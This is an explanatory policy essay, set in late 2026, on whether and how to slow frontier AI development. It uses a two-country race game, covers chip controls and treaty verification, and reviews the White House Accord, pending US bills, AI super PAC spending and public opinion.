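The developers most willing to slow down are probably those who worry most about safety. If they slow down and others don't, the most capable AI will come from people who take less care, or from a government that would use it to control its own citizens and threaten its neighbours. The careful developers will also lose the influence that comes with being ahead.

Restraint can raise the total risk. In a made-up example, careful developers have an 80 per cent chance of building a very powerful AI first, and a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if they do. If careless rivals get there first, the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent. The overall risk is 14 per cent. If the careful developers slow down, halving their own risk to 5 per cent but cutting their chance of being first to 40 per cent, the overall risk rises to 20 per cent. If their chance of being first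 fell only to 70 per cent, the overall risk would drop to 12.5 per cent. The effect of a slowdown therefore depends heavily on how much it reduces the careful developers' chance of being first.

Some advocates of pacing accept much of this. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing and using AI, and Amodei's September essay called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world. Others use the argument to oppose any restraint. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the day after President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". Transformer objects that the argument serves the companies that make it. That is a good reason to check the argument, but it could still be right.

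### A game for two countries

Two countries each choose whether to race or to pace. The prize from advanced AI is worth 10. They split it equally if they make the same choice, and a country that races alone takes all of it. Racing can also cause a catastrophe, which destroys the prize and inflicts a further loss of L on each country. The chance of a catastrophe is zero if both pace, 20 per cent if one races and 30 per cent if both do.

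| | What a country gets on average | If L = 10 | If L = 20 | If L = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| It races alone | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2L | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| It paces alone | −0.2L | −2 | −4 | −8 |
| Both race | 0.7 × 5 − 0.3L | 0.5 | −2.5 | −8.5 |

If the rival paces, racing is the better choice when L is below 15, because 8 − 0.2L is then more than 5. If the rival races, racing is the better choice when L is below 35, because 3.5 − 0.3L is then more than −0.2L.

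If L is below 15, each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paced. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The race argument is correct in this case, because neither country can rely on the other's unenforced promise to pace. If L is between 15 and 35, each country does best by copying the other, so it is stable for both to race or for both to pace. If L is above 35, each country does best by pacing, whatever the other does, because joining the race adds more danger than half the prize is worth.

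In the middle range the choice depends on trust. A country should pace if it thinks the chance that its rival will pace is greater than

(35 − L) / (5 + L).

It needs to be 60 per cent sure if L is 20, but only 14 per cent sure if L is 30. John Strand, who owns a security company, made the same point in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* when he said that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do it too.

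Nobody knows the value of L, so governments have to act on their beliefs about it. A government that puts L at 10 will race. If its rival puts L at 25 but knows that the first government will race, the rival will race too, though it would have paced with a partner that shared its view. Which of these games the countries are playing depends on their beliefs about the danger and on whether they trust each other.

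Supporters of the race argument would say that a country pacing alone loses more than the prize, because it may end up under its rival's power. If this domination costs it another 5 whenever there is no catastrophe, the upper limit rises from 35 to 75, and a country that puts L at 20 has to be 85 per cent sure that its rival will pace for pacing to be worthwhile. Fear of domination therefore makes it much harder to pace alone, but the lower limit stays at 15, so a country has no new reason to race against a rival that it knows is pacing.

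The game also assumes that the winner takes everything. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal lead in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. If a lone racer took 7 of the 10 and left its rival 3, racing would be the best choice whatever the other side did only if L were below 3. Pacing would be the best choice whatever the other side did if L were above 11. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

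### Where the two countries stand

Parrack estimates that the United States leads China by a few months in AI research and has nine times as much AI computing power. Even if Chinese models caught up, the United States could therefore use far more AI in its economy and armed forces.

**Chips.** The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, partly to protect its lead in AI. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. The most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had ordered few because China is trying to build its own chips,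 and that he thought China was probably many years behind.

In November the Commerce Department also restricted the use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. If these controls work, they will slow Chinese AI development even though China has not agreed to a slowdown.

Chinese developers can also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. Parrack warns that distillation, along with the theft of models and research secrets, could let China make up much or all of the American lead overnight. It is unclear how much distillation has helped so far. If Chinese progress comes mostly from copying, it will slow when American progress does and the lead will survive, but if it comes mostly from Chinese research, each month of American restraint shortens the lead.

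Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's September essay calling for a slower pace of AI development. Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". TechRadar reports that Beijing accused the essay's supporters of following a "Cold War playbook", and that a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI. China had some reason to be suspicious, since Amodei asked for its cooperation while warning against a Chinese lead, and he wants to keep the chip controls. But Guo did not say that China would refuse a slowdown that applied equally to both countries.

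When China's leader, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes both agreements but no limit on AI development. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists competition over technology among the questions the leaders left unresolved.

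Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to report through the channel. By mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A working channel could still build some trust, because each side would learn whether the other reports its failures honestly.

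The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi, in Xinhua's account, called on both countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", so it is little guide to whether either country would accept a limit that put it at a disadvantage. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

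### Slow down within the lead, pause first, or keep going?

Amodei would slow down without giving up the American lead. On 6 December he restated this, writing that the United States should not pause unless China did. He called the chance of China joining a global pause "very low" but added that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). In his November essay he also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, and he did not make that promise conditional on what China did.

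This plan avoids the dilemma in the game, because a country that is far enough ahead can slow down for a while without losing the prize. But the delay can't exceed the lead if the country is to stay ahead. If the United States is six months ahead and halves its speed while China keeps going, China catches up after a year, and American AI is then six months behind where it would have been. A gentler slowdown would last longer, but China would still catch up once the delay reached six months. To get the year or two of delay that Amodei wants, China would have to slow down as well, whether by choice, because of chip controls or because it had less to copy.

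Parrack is more optimistic because he measures the American lead in computing power instead of months. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American company could match its rival's research with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Parrack adds that a slower pace would give American companies time to protect their models from theft. His argument supports slowing to China's pace, but not stopping. It would be weaker if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate.

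The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause first, negotiate afterwards and resume only if China insisted on racing. In the game, this aims to move both countries from the stable outcome where both race to the one where both pause, by giving China a reason to trust the United States. A pause is more convincing than a promise because China can see that the United States is giving something up by stopping its own companies.

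This plan might not leave enough time to negotiate. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a lone American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Arms agreements usually take much longer to negotiate. American officials would have to judge within months whether China was bargaining in good faith or using the talks to catch up, and China would have a strong incentive to make stalling look like good faith.

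Trump's answer is to keep going. Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and Bessent argues that staying ahead is the best defence against Chinese models that criminals use in cyberattacks. Racing is the right choice in the game if the danger is small, or if it is moderate and China is certain to race. But American racing makes Chinese racing more likely, so predicting that China will never hold back can help make it race. If the danger is great enough, racing is a mistake even if China races.

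Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would slow American companies by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, compared with a tenfold American lead in computing power. This is a good reply to the claim that any safety rule would make America lose the race to China, but it is less useful for defending a strict cap on research, which would slow companies far more. The post also points out that most supporters of a full pause want it to apply to both countries.

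### How could each side check the other?

Inspection can make an agreement stable when trust is not enough. In the game with L at 10, each country would normally race. A country that keeps the agreement gets 5. One that cheats gets 6 if nobody notices, but only 0.5 if its rival finds out early enough to race too. Cheating becomes the worse choice once the chance of being caught is above about 18 per cent. If L is zero, that chance has to be above 67 per cent, so governments that think AI is safe need much better inspectors than governments that are afraid of it.

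One of Lifland's two models for a deal with China is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. The institute wants to stop the development of superintelligence until somebody knows how to make it safe, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and their inspectors would check compliance mainly by controlling AI chips, which are expensive, come from few factories and are needed in large numbers to train a frontier model.

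1. *Find the chips.* Intelligence agencies and police look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Officials track new chips from the factory.
2. *Gather them.* Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
3. *Watch what they do.* Inspectors with physical access check whether chips are training new models or running old ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips could later take over some of this work.
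4. *Limit training.* The treaty bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
5. *Limit research.* Governments ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect. They check this through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and whistleblowers.

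The upper limit on training is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models and developing narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions at first, and other members might eventually act to disrupt their projects.

Scher and colleagues think this would have worked technically if governments had adopted it in 2025, though they admit that the political will did not exist. Verification would have several weak points.

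Chips that companies have already sold are hard to find. If an H100 does 500 trillion useful operations a second, a thousand of them, which would have cost about $31 million, would reach the treaty's upper limit in about three weeks. A government could easily afford that and might well hide the chips, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme. But the same chips would take more than 60 years to complete a training run a thousand times larger, so a country trying to build a much stronger model in secret would need either a huge, conspicuous data centre or better algorithms.

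Algorithms are therefore the more serious problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. Today, the 16 chips that anyone could legally keep would need about four years to train a model at the upper limit. After four years of progress at that rate, they could train an equally capable model in less than three weeks. That is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. Inspectors cannot count research advances, so they would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers. Speaking to a foreign inspector is far riskier for a researcher in an authoritarian country.

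The draft also relies on only a few thousand or tens of thousands of people being able to do this research. That becomes less reassuring as AI models do more of it themselves. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can do a large part of AI research, limits on training are no longer enough, and inspectors must also control how people run existing models. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this point is getting closer. Inspecting how models are run would be much more intrusive, because a model helping with forbidden research could run on the same chips as one answering customers' questions.

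American chip controls may make verification harder too. They help the United States stay ahead, but they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Foreign inspectors would find those chips harder to track than chips from the few factories that now supply everyone.

An agreement between two countries to slow down might be no easier to check than a ban. Inspectors would need to know how much research each company was doing, whereas under a ban any large training run would be a violation. A domestic auditor can read a company's computer logs, but a rival government would have to trust that the logs were complete. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be harder to agree on than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

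Inspectors also cannot stop a country from leaving openly. If the chips still exist, it could start training soon after withdrawing, leaving others little time to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend that time to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose not to require this because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

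## Who is setting the pace of AI, and by what rules?

In December 2026 the companies that build frontier models still decide how fast to improve them. No federal law in the United States limits that speed. The White House has held back particular releases and collected voluntary promises. A few states make companies disclose their safety practices, and the European Union regulates models sold there. Members of Congress have written bills that would give the government a say in the pace, but none has passed.

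### The accelerationist turn of 2025

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. In July the White House published *Winning the Race*, its plan for AI. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, the plan called for removing regulations, reconsidering federal funding for states based on how they treat AI, and reviewing past actions by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. It also supported more energy and chip production. Much of this is in line with Andreessen's views. But the plan also backed research on interpretability, model evaluations and biosecurity, so it included some steering as well as acceleration.

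The administration and its allies then tried to override state AI laws, a step known as preemption. The state laws on frontier models are mild. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists three that Anthropic supported, in California, New York and Illinois, and describes them as transparency laws. They require companies to disclose safety procedures and serious incidents, which does not directly slow anyone down. But states can pass stronger laws whenever Congress fails to act, and the California bill with a waiting period shows that some legislators want to.

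In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that clause. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would preempt state laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

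In *Failing the Future*, Leicht calls the early version of this policy "empty" preemption because it would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal ones. He wrote in spring 2026 that accelerationists had fought to a draw, with no ban on state laws and no substantial regulation, even though their party controlled the White House and both houses of Congress. He thought this strategy would fail even on its own terms, because people who spend years denying that any law is needed have no proposals ready when voters demand one, so their opponents write it.

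Congress has since moved in the direction he expected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June 2026 that would have preempted state laws for three years. By December, none of the three main bills on frontier AI would have preempted stronger state laws.

### What the political money achieved

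Leading the Future, the accelerationists' main political fund, is a network of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and its backers include Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leicht explains that the fund hoped to copy Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that defeated a few critics so visibly that other politicians became afraid to regulate the industry.

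The best-known target of the super PAC Leading the Future was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. A rival network called Public First, which supports AI regulation, also spent money on the race. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites figures from The Intercept showing that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million, more than 40 per cent, supporting or opposing Bores. He lost in June and said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

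Leicht had predicted that this race would settle little, whoever won. A defeat frightens politicians only if its cause is obvious, and Bores's defeat had several possible causes. The attacks had also brought him publicity and donations. Leading the Future then became more cautious. By 26 October, it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and had $34 million left, and just 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, which reports these figures, Sledge (2026) attributes the change of tactics to a backlash from both parties.

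The November election results were poor for the AI industry. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, found that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it had spent millions of dollars on the other side and had an interest in saying so.

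A widely quoted figure makes the defeat look larger than it was. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side favoured by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November. The PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing campaigns and $28.3 million on the winning ones. These totals combine two industries, and most of the lost money was probably crypto's, since Leading the Future had spent so little on general elections by a week earlier. The industries did win many other races, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) points out that their candidates in those races were always going to win.

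The donors' money has not secured a law against state regulation, and it may have made politicians less afraid of the industry. But Congress has not passed binding rules for frontier models either, which is a reasonable result for donors who mainly wanted to be left alone. Nobody can say how much of that delay their money caused, because Congress is slow anyway. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

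### How people received the call for pacing

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September 2026, a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Two of Amodei's main competitors reacted favourably within days. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). OpenAI had already delayed its Astra model that week to strengthen its safeguards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more cautious.

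Endorsements like these are weak evidence that someone is willing to slow down. Musk had also signed the 2023 letter and then started an AI company. OpenAI gave stronger evidence when it stopped its frontier training on 20 September, but nine days into that pause it launched a range of products meant to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant. A company that slows its research but continues its business as usual gives up little, at least for a few days.

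Some politicians wanted to turn the companies' offers into law. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but argued that legislation had to require every company to accept them. He compared the situation with social media, where he thought Congress had failed by letting companies regulate themselves.

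The White House resisted, and Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Amodei as a bogeyman for the president's supporters. Leavy had called the slowdown a gift to China, and *Time* published an opposing opinion piece, *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026). Critics of the industry attacked the essay too, but because they thought Amodei wanted to leave too much to the companies.

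### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with Brockman for OpenAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, so the title does not mean that the accord covers only systems that outperform people. The text is about a page long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

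1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

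Every part of the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The text mentions that laws might make sense later, which allowed the signatories to read it differently. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. An auditor who found that the controls had failed would report to the board committee, and the company would decide whether to stop. Such a committee could be a real check at a company with no controlling shareholder, but it is a weaker one at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes that elect the board.

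On 4 October, Trump announced a task force to carry out the policy. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The group also had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). It adopted a charter in mid-October and met the six companies on 3 December to agree on dates. SpaceX took the place of xAI, which it now owns.

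By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim to" have its board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These dates are soon enough to test whether the companies meant what they signed. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. OpenAI already had four outside organisations at work in November.

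The accord also gives an incomplete picture of what the government does. Although the administration prefers self-policing, it has restricted access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its decisions about individual companies have therefore affected the pace of releases more than any law has. This approach is quick, but it gives companies little idea of what standard they have to meet and allows an official to favour one company over another.

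### Could the proposed laws slow development, and who would decide?

The bills before Congress differ most in whether they cover research inside a company or only the models it releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. A fourth bill would ban some AI systems outright.

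| Bill | Could it slow development? | Who would decide? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Only if the government blocked a dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards | Mostly the companies, with independent auditors and a federal power to block |
| MONITOR Act | It could delay releases, because each advanced model would need approval | The federal regulator, relying on independent testers |
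| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes, by limiting how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing them | Federal officials, with government evaluators inside the companies |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, by pausing advanced development and banning some systems | Congress, with a new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill by Obernolte, Trahan and others. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original would have set uniform national rules on audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with the heaviest duties for the largest developers. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The revised version would give officials much better information about the pace of AI but few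 ways to change it.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A published standard would be much better than private requests. But like other limits on release, a licence would not stop a company from using a model in its own research.

Only the SAFE AI Act is aimed directly at that problem. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". "Inputs" would presumably include computing power, so CAISI could impose something like the compute cap that Larsen and Dean propose. It could also require a minimum level of human oversight, and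 Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research.

Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the bill in November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promised civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Commerce Secretary would get that authority almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR has measured, models would by then handle tasks 32 times as long as when the bill passed. The delay makes sense because CAISI would have to hire evaluators and write standards that could survive a court challenge. But it means the strongest of the three bills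 would do little during the period when Amodei expects the danger to grow fastest.

The SAFE draft would also let officials set limits on growth without Congress deciding how strict those limits should be. A cautious administration might therefore halve the speed of research, while an accelerationist one might never use the power. Congress could reduce this uncertainty by writing a default into the law, such as Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days, and letting the regulator adjust it.

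Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go furthest with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that it would outlaw superintelligent systems and others with listed "precursor" traits. The bill removes most of the discretion in the SAFE draft, but its effect depends on how it defines these systems. Too broad a list of traits would ban useful systems that already exist, and too narrow a list would let developers work around the law. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which would face the problem Amodei raised, that no natural line separates it from ordinary research with AI tools.

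The AI Kill Switch Act, a more modest bill that a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July, might be easier to pass. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would not slow AI development by itself, but it is the kind of preparation Carlsmith means by building the brakes.

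Democrats will control both houses from January, which improves the prospects of all these bills. But Trump could veto any of them, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. The SAFE draft has one Republican sponsor so far.

The European Union already has a binding law, though it affects the pace of AI development only indirectly. Under its AI Act, developers who sell general-purpose models in Europe have had to meet safety duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the Act presumes to carry systemic risk. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and can order it to restrict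 or withdraw a model. These duties may delay a launch while a company finishes its tests, but the Act sets no waiting period or limit on computing power for research. It also mostly does not cover models that a company uses only in-house. A company that finds the rules too burdensome can launch later in Europe without slowing its research. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as software that screens job applicants.

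### Do the leading companies want rules that protect their lead?

An industry's leading companies often benefit from regulation. Suppose safety testing costs every developer $100 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on testing, while one with $200 million would spend half. A rule that froze every company at its present level would be even better for the leader, since nobody could overtake it.

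Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, applies this suspicion to Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He believes Amodei is sincere, but finds that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and would bind the company only until they got in its way. Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, and he was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

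Karpf's best argument concerns embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who works among its staff with the same skills and a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and will have a reason to stay on good terms with the company until then. Karpf expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

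METR's work at Anthropic this autumn supports both sides. Unlike Enron's auditors, METR publicly criticised its host's risk report, but it could not overrule Anthropic's redactions. Evaluators can apparently be honest without power over the company they evaluate, and a law could give them some.

Karpf is less convincing when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Three months earlier, Amodei had asked for binding rules like those for aircraft, with mandatory outside testing and government power to block or reverse a release. Some of his proposals would also hurt the leading company most. A waiting period keeps a company from using its best model in research while its rivals catch up, so Anthropic would lose more from it than a company a few months behind.

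Anthropic's requests to legislators matter more than its chief executive's essays. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. He feared that a weak law would use up the political opportunity for a strong one. Amodei's November outline again included a power to block models and added the waiting period, so the company may have changed its mind under criticism, or its lobbyists may have been asking for what they thought could pass. Its response to the SAFE draft would be a good test, because that bill would give the government control over Anthropic's own research.

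The objection that leading companies would write the rules to suit themselves is a reason for someone else to write them, not a reason to reject pacing in general. Karpf himself holds that nothing about AI's future is inevitable and that regulation shapes what companies find profitable. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, who argues that the agency could be much tougher on the industry under existing law. Congress can also reduce the advantage to large companies by setting lighter duties for small ones, as the original FRONTIER Act did.

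### What do voters want?

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI development. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI down, and only 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Hashim and colleagues report that a more recent poll for the news site Transformer found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown.

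Politicians can infer from these answers that supporting a slowdown is unlikely to be unpopular, but the answers are much less useful for choosing a policy. A person who favours safety rules in a survey has not had to consider that the rules might delay a treatment by a year or let a Chinese company catch up, and may never have heard of a compute cap. Polls are also a poor measure of how much people care, since someone who wants slower AI can still vote on the price of food.

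Votes on data centres are better evidence of strong feeling, because people had to turn out and decide something. On 3 November voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, finds that anger over data centres also helped Democrats win several important races.

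Not all of this counts as support for pacing. Opponents of data centres complain mainly about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and many of them would object just as strongly to an aluminium smelter. Amodei thinks the hostility is largely an outlet for wider worries about AI and the economy. That may be true of some voters, but the ballot measures did not record voters' reasons. The votes also took place only where local opposition was already strong enough to put the question on the ballot.

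Blocking data centres could still slow AI if enough places did it, since companies need somewhere to put their chips. But it would be a poor method, because a shortage of computing power raises prices for hospitals as well as for companies training dangerous models, and those companies can probably pay more. A developer that one town turns away may also build in the next state or abroad. Voters who worry about frontier research have had few chances to vote on it, apart from the occasional candidate such as Bores.
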